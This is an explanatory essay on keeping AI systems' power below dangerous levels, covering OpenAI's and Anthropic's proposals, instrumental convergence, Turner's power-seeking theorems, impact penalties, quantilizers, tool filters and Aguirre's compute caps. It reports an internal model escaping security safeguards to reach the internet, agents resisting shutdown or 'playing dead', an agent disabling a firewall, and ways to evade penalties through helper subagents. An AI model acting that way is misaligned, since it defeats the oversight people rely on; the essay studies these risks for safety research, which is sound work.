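# Whether an AI system's power can be kept below a dangerous level, and who should set that level

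## What it means to limit an AI system's power

A limit on an AI system's power is a rule or design feature that keeps what the system can bring about below a level that people judge dangerous. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits of roughly this kind in an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The essay was about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in most kinds of thinking (laws and companies define the word differently). They wrote that how far it should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer", and suggested no figure. In a post that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduced, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details will matter a lot.

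In the same month, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build more capable successors. Parts of that process already run without people. In October, as Business Standard reported, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits by repeatedly proposing a design and revising it using feedback from an automated evaluator, with no human input between rounds. The European Union, California and New York have laws that make large developers assess risks, publish safety frameworks or report serious incidents, but none of these laws limits how quickly models may improve themselves.

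Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues what people intend, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Their limit applies to intelligence, which is only part of what makes a system hard to control. A crude program can black out a city if it has authority over the power grid, and a brilliant system changes very little if it runs on a computer with no network and nobody reads its output.

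### Capability, permissions, influence and power

Suppose that a furniture maker hands its purchasing to an AI agent, a program that takes actions of its own in pursuit of a goal. Four quantities describe the agent's position:

- Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it the tools, time and instructions to do it. The agent can compare quotes, forecast how much oak the factory will need and bargain by email.
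- Permissions are the tools, accounts, money, network access and authority that the system actually has. The agent has a mailbox, a view of the stock records and a company card that declines any order above $5,000.
- Influence is how far the system's outputs change what happens in the world, whether by its own acts or through people who rely on it. Here it shows in the timber that arrives and the suppliers that prosper.
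- Power is an agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. It depends on capability, on permissions and on the resistance the agent meets, such as a clerk who checks every invoice.

Capability, permissions, influence and power can each rise while the other three stay the same. If the firm switches to a model that knows more organic chemistry, only the agent's capability rises, because its job doesn't involve chemistry. If an administrator mistakenly gives the agent rights in a payroll system that the model is too weak to operate, only its permissions grow. If the agent places a thousand orders a month in the busy season instead of fifty, only its influence grows, because it could have placed that many in the quiet season too. If the clerk retires and nobody replaces her, only the agent's power grows. It still buys the same oak with the same model and the same card, so its record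 of orders doesn't show the change, but it could now pay a supplier that does not exist.

In practice the four affect one another. If the firm takes away the agent's card and lets it only recommend purchases, the agent has fewer permissions, but its influence hardly changes if the firm's buyers approve every recommendation unread. Permissions also limit what a system can reach only while it lacks the capability to get around them. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a human contractor called Bob, whose employer pays him for his work and keeps him away from the company bank account. If Bob is a good enough hacker, he may reach the account anyway, and the employer may never find out. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal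 model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard.

### Limits, trigger thresholds and proxy measures

A limit, or cap, is a level that the system may not pass. The furniture maker's card has one, since it declines any order above $5,000 no matter who asks. A trigger threshold is a level that the system may pass only once stated safeguards are in place. The firm might add one by requiring a manager to countersign any order above $1,000. OpenAI proposes both limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people and capability thresholds that developers may cross after showing that their safeguards are sufficient.

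OpenAI's limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as people's own capabilities grow, and a limit that rises whenever good evidence arrives works much like a series of thresholds. The default still differs, because a developer facing a threshold knows beforehand what it must show to proceed, while a limit stays where it is until someone with the authority to move it decides to do so.

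Amodei's speed limit instead restricts the rate of progress. In Anthropic's first version, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's call for a slower pace to slowing down to 50. After reading the new offer, he changed the 50 to 85. He advises stopping the car. Even if he is wrong about where the danger begins, a speed limit gives more time for safety work without limiting how capable AI systems eventually become.

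An AI system's power is what it could do, mostly in situations that never arise, so no one can measure it directly. But a rule is of little use unless two inspectors who apply it to the same system get the same answer. Rule-makers therefore use a proxy measure, something they can count that stands in for power. The furniture maker, for example, cares about damage and caps dollars per order. The cap limits damage only loosely, because the agent can split a $20,000 purchase into five orders of $4,000, and $300 of the wrong solvent may do more harm than $4,900 of plywood.

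The usual proposed measures of an AI model's power are test scores and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. To cross the first threshold, a developer would have to meet criteria that focus on monitorability, or how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why.

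Perplexity, compute and test scores all track capability. Two copies of one model have the same perplexity even if one has the furniture maker's card and the other runs on a computer without a network. A rule based on any of these measures therefore limits power only by limiting capability, and does nothing about permissions or a missing invoice clerk. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of how much more capable than people a system may become before restrictions apply, and no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor.

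### Why power is the worry

An AI system can do harm without gaining any power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist when engineers take away its control of the grid. Carlsmith thinks a system that did such things would be far more dangerous because, unlike nuclear contamination, which is merely hard to clean up, it would work against the people trying to fix the problem.

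The reason to expect such behaviour is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, including resources and staying switched on. The claim goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. His standard example is a machine whose goal is to play good chess, which has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off because it could then no longer play (*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, 2016). The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success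 for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

An AI system can seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for that reason, and remarks that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal among people, although nobody has a drive to do it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, makes the same point about an AI that manages a company's supply chain. The furniture maker's agent would fill more orders on time with a larger budget, a second supplier account and no clerk in the way, whatever it was buying.

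A modest goal does not necessarily stop an agent from acquiring resources. Bostrom describes an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. It would stop only if checking had a relevant drawback or another action promised more. Bostrom expects this tendency to weaken in agents that have no easy way to gain resources or that compete with others of similar strength, since they may find further acquisition not worth the effort. His instrumental convergence thesis predicts which intermediate goals an agent will pursue, but not which actions it will take.

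Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false of the systems people actually build. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent, since an agent with more options is more likely to be able to get an outcome it prefers (Turner and colleagues formalized a similar argument in 2019). As one piece of evidence, he cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to seize and move the blocks and ramps in the arena, and the hiders learned to lock them in place. This shows that agents can learn to control resources when they are rewarded for something else. It is weak evidence about systems whose trainers try to prevent such behavior, because OpenAI did not try to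 prevent it here. If anything, Carlsmith thinks, OpenAI set the game up to see whether tool use would emerge.

Sceptics object that most people plan and pursue goals without spending their lives amassing power. Carlsmith replies that gaining it is usually too hard to be worthwhile. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. His reply seems right insofar as restraint depends on circumstances, but it leaves open whether training could produce systems that never consider plans to gain power. Carlsmith allows that it might, since developers will select against any grab for power that they can see. He adds that such a system would have to understand how power would serve its goal and consistently ignore this, which he calls "a delicate dance". He also lists this step among those where the abstractions in his argument are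 most likely to mislead.

### Three things to control

Carlsmith divides the prevention of unintended power-seeking into two tasks. Designers have to give a system objectives that don't lead to such behavior on some set of inputs, and they or others have to make sure that the system receives only those inputs. The more inputs the objectives can handle, the less anyone needs to restrict what the system encounters. For example, the furniture maker's agent may behave well with ordinary quotes and stock figures, but its owner then has to worry about unusual inputs, such as a stranger's email offering it a login to a competitor's server. Carlsmith considers controlling a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances as ways to get this combination right. He thinks some mix of the three might well work, though each has problems.

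Designers could limit a system's power through its objectives, by penalising high-impact actions or giving it short-term goals. An agent concerned only with this week's orders has little use for resources that won't be useful until next year. But people want factories and companies run over the long term. Current training methods also search for systems that score well on some external test, and give developers little direct control over the resulting system's objectives.

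One way to control an AI system's capabilities is to specialise it. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy seems much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. Another way is to prevent a system from learning risky skills while it is in use. Limiting capabilities is difficult because developers have strong commercial incentives to scale up, and a safety strategy that works only at today's level of capability will become outdated as models improve.

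An AI system's circumstances consist of its options, meaning what it could do if it tried, and its incentives, meaning which of those options serve its objectives. A spending limit on a payment card removes an option, while an audit that would catch a false invoice reduces the incentive to submit one. Engineers have long limited options through the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions and power its task needs. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists it among the design principles of safety-critical industries that could make AI safer. The weakness of this approach is that the restrictions have to improve as fast as the agent does.

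People take five positions on limits, depending on which controls they trust. Some rely on objectives and would build agents that do not gain power. Others rely on capabilities and want a fixed limit on how capable AI may become. A third group would let that limit rise as developers prove their safeguards, so the permitted level would depend on how well people control the system's objectives and circumstances. A fourth relies on circumstances and would limit what AI may do, whatever its capability. The fifth holds that even modest power is dangerous and doubts that any one of these controls is enough. Carlsmith makes part of the case for this view, arguing that a system good only at hacking could copy itself widely and that one good only at biology could design a new virus.

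The positions differ on whether anyone can measure capability well enough to base a limit on it, whether competing companies and states would keep to that limit, how much risk is worth taking for the benefits, and who has the authority to decide. Altman and Brockman leave the decision about superintelligence to society but don't name an institution that would make it.

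## Building agents that avoid gaining power

Researchers who trust control of objectives would give an agent goals that leave it no reason to gain power. The case for this is strongest for very capable systems, which may be able to get around a card limit or a locked server. An agent that has no use for more money or access won't try to. The restraint would also apply in situations the designers never thought of, and nobody would have to measure the agent's capability first. If it worked, the furniture maker could let a very capable system do its purchasing, and the system would buy only the oak, even with the payroll password in its inbox.

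To build an agent that avoids gaining power, designers have to turn "don't gain power" into something a machine can calculate and then decide how much weight to give it relative to the agent's task, and both steps have turned out to be hard.

### Low-impact AI

One approach is to limit how much the agent changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider an AI whose goal is to filter spam from an account. A weak system would sort the messages, but a very powerful one could shut down the internet, which also stops spam. The usual remedy is to add conditions to the goal, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone, and the list has to grow as the AI's power does. Armstrong and Levinstein would keep the simple goal and subtract a general penalty for impact:

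U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact counts against that success. Only u has an upper bound, so that no success at the task can outweigh unlimited impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact against a world in which it was never switched on. To make that world possible, the start signal could pass through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. The AI then compares how likely each future is if the signal arrives with how likely it is if the signal fails. Switching on a computer moves atoms, and the effects grow with time, so every future would differ if described in full detail. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty, R, is the largest gap between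 the two probabilities for any combination of values. Nobody has to measure the quantities, since the AI only estimates them. The two hope that the AI can't take over anything important without shifting some of these quantities. An AI that already ran the world could set them all to their expected values, so the penalty has to stop it before it starts taking over.

The penalty R is based on probabilities compared in advance, so it doesn't count unpredictable accidents. If the AI serves apricots to a fickle voter at breakfast and they happen to change the result of a close election, the penalty is small despite the large effect, because the effect couldn't have been predicted.

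People want an AI to have some impact, and much of the paper is about how to allow the kind they want. Designers could exempt the content of the AI's messages from the penalty, which would still block other routes of influence but leave the messages as dangerous as before. They could also split a task between AIs. For example, to deflect an asteroid with a laser, one AI computes the horizontal aim and another the vertical, each considering only the case in which the other is off. Neither AI's answer would matter in that case, so both count as low-impact, yet together they hit the asteroid. This fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working.

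Armstrong and Levinstein also worry about having the AI itself calculate R, because a system that can modify itself might change the part that makes the estimate. A low-impact AI should want its successors to be low-impact too, but they don't find this fully reassuring. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this and later proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) still call a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

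### A formal definition of power

Another approach measures what the agent could do instead of what it changes. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent's surroundings. The model has a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function represents a goal by giving every state a score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and a far-sighted agent has a γ near 1.

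The power of a state s is the average, over many goals, of the best the agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect for a given goal, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

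Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave its current state, its power is 1/2, the average of one random draw. If it can settle in whichever of two states is better, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4, and with 99 it is 0.99. Each additional option increases the agent's power, but by less than the previous one did.

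The result depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal considered is to be switched off, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each goal with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states.

Suppose an agent maximises its average reward over an endless future and can end up switched off, running in the workshop or running in the warehouse. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these conditions. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With a thousand possible end conditions, being off is best in only one in a thousand arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Whenever one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, the larger set is best for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the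 smaller, because swapping the rewards turns any goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. Since an agent cannot leave shutdown, optimal agents of this kind tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

"Power-seeking" is mild in most of Turner and colleagues' examples. In the video game Pac-Man, it means not running into a ghost on the first move. Their theorems cover staying alive and keeping options open. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

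### What the theorems leave open about trained systems

The philosophers David Thorstad and Dmitri Gallow have questioned how much the theorems show about the systems people train. The proofs cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when they are superhuman. They expect the main conclusions to carry over but do not prove it.

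A bigger problem with counting goals is that developers don't choose them at random. A goal that favours shutdown may be one in a thousand among its rearrangements, but most of those rearrangements are goals that nobody would write down, such as rewarding the furniture maker's agent for one particular pattern of sawdust. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

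*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) closes part of the first gap. It extends the argument from optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. The procedure has to be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can direct it toward different outcomes. Turner adds in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that useful training processes often have this property.

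But counting settings doesn't show how likely training is to arrive at them. The theorems support the weaker claim that accepting shutdown is unusual among possible goals, so developers who want it have to aim for it and check that they got it.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's own method for aiming at it is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later, which is no use if the agent has already broken the machinery or hidden from its operators. They want the agent to keep its ability to pursue other goals roughly where it was, in the hope that the right goal is affected in the same way. For each action it considers, the agent does the following:

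1. It takes a set of auxiliary goals, which the designers supply. These can be random, and the right goal need not be among them.
2. For each auxiliary goal, it estimates the most reward it could still earn after taking the action, and the most it could earn after doing nothing for one step.
3. It adds up the differences, counting gains and losses alike as positive numbers.
4. It divides the sum by a scale, normally the total it could earn on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. The result is the penalty.
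5. It multiplies the penalty by a number λ and subtracts the result from the reward for its task.

In symbols, with Q for the reward attainable on auxiliary goal i and ∅ for doing nothing:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose an agent could earn 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 12, 5 and 4 after taking some action. The absolute differences add up to 3, and dividing by the scale of 20 gives a penalty of 0.15. With λ at 0.67, the penalty lowers the agent's reward for the action by about 0.1.

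AUP penalises an agent for gains in its ability to reach its goals as well as for losses, so it limits power as well as damage. Escaping shutdown, for example, is a gain on nearly all goals, because an agent can't pursue any goal after it is switched off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from escaping.

The first tests used five small grid worlds. In four of them the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earned 1 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Each world also had a side effect the agent was supposed to avoid: jamming a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting the rescued vase back on the belt or blocking a pallet on its way to a worker. The researchers scored the side effect at −2, but the agent never saw this score. By default, the agent trained for 6,000 episodes with 30 random auxiliary goals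 and λ set to 0.67.

As few as five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour, which suggests that the ability to reach one goal correlates with the ability to reach others. However, the basic version of AUP, which learns by trial and error without a model of its environment, failed in the world with the off-switch. That is the only one of the five worlds that tests whether the agent lets people stop it.

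*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. These worlds are chaotic, and a careless agent can easily destroy patterns unrelated to its task. Across four tasks, the method needed only one random auxiliary goal for the agent to finish its work and avoid many side effects, with modest overhead. This is good evidence that the method works beyond toy mazes, but SafeLife gives an agent no opportunity to deceive operators or take money. In his thesis, Turner says that he has a way to reduce an agent's impact, but not one that reliably prevents it from seeking power.

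### Choosing the weight on the penalty

An AUP agent's choices depend on λ, the weight on its penalty. Suppose an agent has two plans. In Plan A, it does the job honestly, for a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.2. In Plan B, it seizes control of the supply chain, for a reward of 1.5 and a penalty of 2. Doing nothing earns 0 and has no penalty.

| λ | Plan A (1 − 0.2λ) | Plan B (1.5 − 2λ) | Doing nothing | The agent's choice |
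|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.30 | 0 | Plan B |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0 | Plan A |
| 6 | −0.20 | −10.50 | 0 | Doing nothing |

Plan A scores higher than plan B when λ is above 0.5/1.8, or about 0.28, and higher than doing nothing when λ is below 5. Between those values, the agent is both safe and useful.

Now suppose that plan A, the honest plan, is more disruptive and has a penalty of 1.5. It beats plan B only if λ is above 1, and it beats doing nothing only if λ is below about 0.67. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the agent never picks plan A. It picks plan B and seizes control if λ is below 0.75, and does nothing if λ is above 0.75.

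When the dangerous plan has both the higher reward and the higher penalty, a workable λ exists only if the safe plan earns more reward per unit of penalty. In the first case, plan A earns 5 per unit and plan B earns 0.75. In the second, plan A earns only 0.67. Greater capability could rule out a workable λ in the first case too, because an agent that found a way to earn 12 from plan B would get 6 per unit. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper bound on the task score is meant to prevent this. If no plan can score more than 1.5, seizing control can't earn the agent 12.

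Designers usually won't know the penalty of the worst plan, because they may not have thought of that plan. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing is therefore exactly 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes if λ is above 1.

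Armstrong and Levinstein considered the same procedure for their μ and thought it unsafe. The designers might turn the dial down through a million settings at which the AI does nothing, and the next setting might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. This happens at 0.75 in the second version of the example. They also doubt that a safe range always exists. Even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI research, in which case every useful act would have a large impact.

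Somebody therefore has to choose λ by judging how much disruption is acceptable to finish a task. Building the limit into the agent still leaves open who should make that judgement.

### Baselines, helpers and playing dead

The definition of "doing nothing" matters as much as λ. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it incurs a penalty when a clock's hands move. If it compares the world with how it would be had the agent never acted, it has a reason to undo its own work. In the vase example, the agent could rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put it back on the belt to be smashed, as it would have been without the agent. AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes both problems.

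Because of this choice, AUP can miss delayed effects, which is why the basic agent failed in the world with the off-switch. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. If it did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so acting at once hardly changed its ability to stay on. In a simple version of the case, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250 (with γ at 0.996). To correct this, the agent can run a model of the world forward and compare acting once and then doing nothing with doing nothing throughout. The researchers' planning agents looked up to nine steps ahead. A purchasing agent might need months to gain control of its suppliers, and its model would have to predict that result.

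An agent may also get around the penalty by giving power to something else, because AUP measures only the agent's own ability to reach other goals. The furniture maker's agent could set up a second program with access to the bank account, one that shares its goal but doesn't take its orders. If the agent's own options stayed about the same, the penalty would be small. One reply is to measure changes in the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, because a helper that takes over the timber trade changes prices no matter who controls it. But that brings back the difficulty of defining impact. Another reply is to forbid helpers outright. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) allows for a rule that shutdown counts as safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents, though it notes that this may be difficult to quantify.

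Their main subject is fragility. Developers test an agent in one setting and use it in another, so good behaviour in the first is worth little if small differences can destroy it. They concentrate on shutdown, since nearly any agent that wants power has to stay on to use it, and prove results for two kinds of agent:

- For agents that come close to the best possible score on a known goal, suppose that every such agent shuts down within N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, agents that meet a standard twice as strict will shut down within N + 1 steps.
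- For agents such as language models, which respond in similar ways to similar inputs, they limit how quickly the chance of shutting down can fall as the setting changes.

The result for near-optimal agents has an exception, called "playing dead". If the new setting contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but lets the agent leave again, an arbitrarily small change can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does. Such a state is like a computer's sleep mode. The exception is worrying because a capable agent might create the state itself.

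The proofs also start from an agent already known to be safe. Gunter and colleagues don't claim to show how to build one, and they say the general problem of making agents cooperate with human correction is still open. Earlier work got an agent to accept shutdown by making it prefer being off to every other state. That agent is safe but useless, because it switches itself off at the first opportunity.

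### Agents that don't maximise

Another way to weaken an agent's incentive to gain power is to stop it from looking for the best plan. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. If the target is 50 on-time deliveries of oak, the agent doesn't need to control the supply chain, but it could still choose to, since that plan also meets the target. The agent's safety therefore depends on which acceptable plan it finds first.

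A quantilizer starts from a collection of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those an ordinary buyer might take. It ranks them by how well they serve the task and picks one at random from the best fraction q. This makes a disaster at most 1/q times as likely as picking at random from the whole collection would. For example, if one in a million of the buyer's possible actions is disastrous and q is 1%, disasters make up at most one in 10,000 of the actions that the quantilizer chooses from, even if they all rank near the top.

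That guarantee holds for a single choice, but the risk adds up over many choices. The guarantee is also only as good as the starting collection, and for a job that no person has ever done, it isn't clear what that collection would be. Somebody also has to choose q, and as with λ, values that make the agent more useful also make it riskier.

### Penalties and filters for language-model agents

AUP needs a reward function and good estimates of how well an agent could achieve auxiliary goals. Today's agents mostly run on language models, which provide neither. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks. Each overseer scores both the agent's proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the difference between the two scores, summed over all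 overseers.

They also have a controller set λ. People choose the rate of violations they will accept, and the controller raises λ after each violation and lowers it after each clean step. With a target of 5% and the step size from their game experiment, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 clean steps to offset one full violation. They prove that the average rate ends up at or below the target even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof relies on the agent always taking the default when λ is above some threshold, which is 5 in the first version of the two-plan example and 0.75 in the second.

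They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which human annotators marked harm, deception, theft and other violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the moves, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one of the games, the unconstrained agent committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and scored 54.0 points on average. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the score stayed about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the score fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 the agent got by always taking the safest move. In a second experiment, on software repairs, weaker models also kept a sabotaging coding agent close to the chosen rate, but the agent produced fewer working repairs.

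This makes the choice easier for a non-specialist, who can understand a 5% violation rate but not a λ of 0.5. But the controller learns from violations that have already happened. Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and a successful grab for power would be one. Their penalty also measures disagreement with a safe default, so it accounts for power only if an overseer is looking for it.

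*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) deals with power more directly, treating an agent's power as the set of tools available to it at a given moment. Many agents now find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to software and data. The SafeMCP program runs on the server that provides the tools. It predicts the state that the agent's next action will lead to, and withholds any tools that could cause irreversible harm from there. If it predicts that the action itself is unsafe, it blocks the action. In the paper's example, an agent with an administrator account disables a firewall to keep its access. When the tool for disabling the firewall is withheld, the agent instead opens the specific ports it needs.

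On ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, SafeMCP raised the safety score of agents running on GPT-4o from 0.42 to 0.99, while their usefulness fell from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and usefulness fell more, from 0.54 to 0.42. The models are several generations old, and Wang and colleagues built the training data with tools from two of their three test suites, so the scores may overstate how well SafeMCP works. They say that getting the filter to work in new domains with little local data is still future work.

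SafeMCP also loses part of the original idea's appeal, because it restricts permissions on a server, which may leave the agent just as inclined to seek the missing tool. The tradeoff may be sensible, since developers can inspect a list of tools far more easily than a language model's goals. But a capable enough agent could look for tools elsewhere.

### Maximising people's power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed in 2025 that an AI should maximise human power instead of working under a cap on its own power. Earlier experiments give the idea some support. Turner and colleagues cite work on games between an agent and a human player, in which agents that minimised the human's control over the game became adversaries and agents that maximised it became helpful.

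An objective of this kind would solve some of the problems above. The agent's score would fall if a helper took power away from people, just as if the agent had taken it, and doing nothing would no longer be the obvious way to stay safe. But the objective doesn't limit the agent's own power, and the agent might need a great deal of it before it could give people many more options. Someone would also have to decide how to add up the power of different people. For example, when the furniture maker buys oak from the sawmill at a lower price, it has more options and the sawmill has fewer.

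## Setting a fixed limit on how capable AI may become

A developer can't be sure that impact penalties, quantilizers and tool filters work on a very capable system without building one. Supporters of a fixed limit think nobody should build one to find out. They would forbid systems above a stated level of capability, however well the developer expects them to behave.

### The case for a line

Nobody has shown how to control an AI system much more capable than the people supervising it. Turner did not find a method that reliably prevents power-seeking, and the agents in his experiments were weak enough for people to check what they had done. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues for preventing the development of superintelligence altogether. His chapter *How to not build AGI* starts from the premise that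 superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The case for a limit can rest on the weaker claim that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, provided that a failure would be permanent.

Aguirre expects that releasing a system would be very hard to reverse, especially once others can build the same thing. He also thinks it is risky to build a system and then hold back its release, because a company that has spent a fortune on it will feel great pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. He therefore wants the limit to apply before development begins.

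Governments can later raise a limit that they set too low, but if they set it too high and lose control of a system, they may never get the chance to lower it. This is a good argument for keeping a limit until someone solves the control problem. It is a weaker argument for a permanent limit, because the harm from waiting keeps growing and some of it is irreversible. For example, raising the limit later doesn't help people who have already died of a disease that a more capable system would have cured.

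A fixed limit is also easier to check than a judgement of safety. The furniture maker's bank can enforce a $5,000 limit in a fraction of a second, but it couldn't enforce a rule against unwise purchases. Aguirre separates AI development that governments should prohibit from development they should manage. Grey areas are acceptable in management, but a prohibition needs a clear definition and a practical test because rivals have to trust each other to obey it. He therefore uses the amount of computation as the measure, though he admits that it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

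### Aguirre's limits on computation

Aguirre proposes two limits, both stated in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

- No more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total may go into any output of an AI model, including the computation used to train it.
- No AI system may run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

Under Aguirre's proposal, developers would also have to report any model above one hundredth of either limit, which means 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He roughly estimates that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and need several months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, the speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second allows about 100,000 H100s to work on one system, and they would reach the total limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days. No AI system had taken that much computation to train when Aguirre published his essay in March 2025.

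The speed limit covers a danger that a limit on training would not. A developer could train a model legally and then run it on so many chips that it did months of work before its supervisors had reviewed any of it.

Both limits depend on which operations count. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre includes every computation whose result could have changed the output. Suppose a developer trains three large models with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, has them write practice examples for a small model, and trains the small one with 10²⁵ FLOP. The small model's total is 1.21 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the training limit, although no single training run used even half the limit. Without this rule, developers could pass capability from model to model and restart the count each time.

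The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material, and it leaves out trial models that people have judged and discarded. These exceptions require some of the judgement that counting was supposed to avoid. If the developer paid staff to edit the practice examples lightly, a regulator would have to decide whether the edits were significant, and therefore whether to count 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

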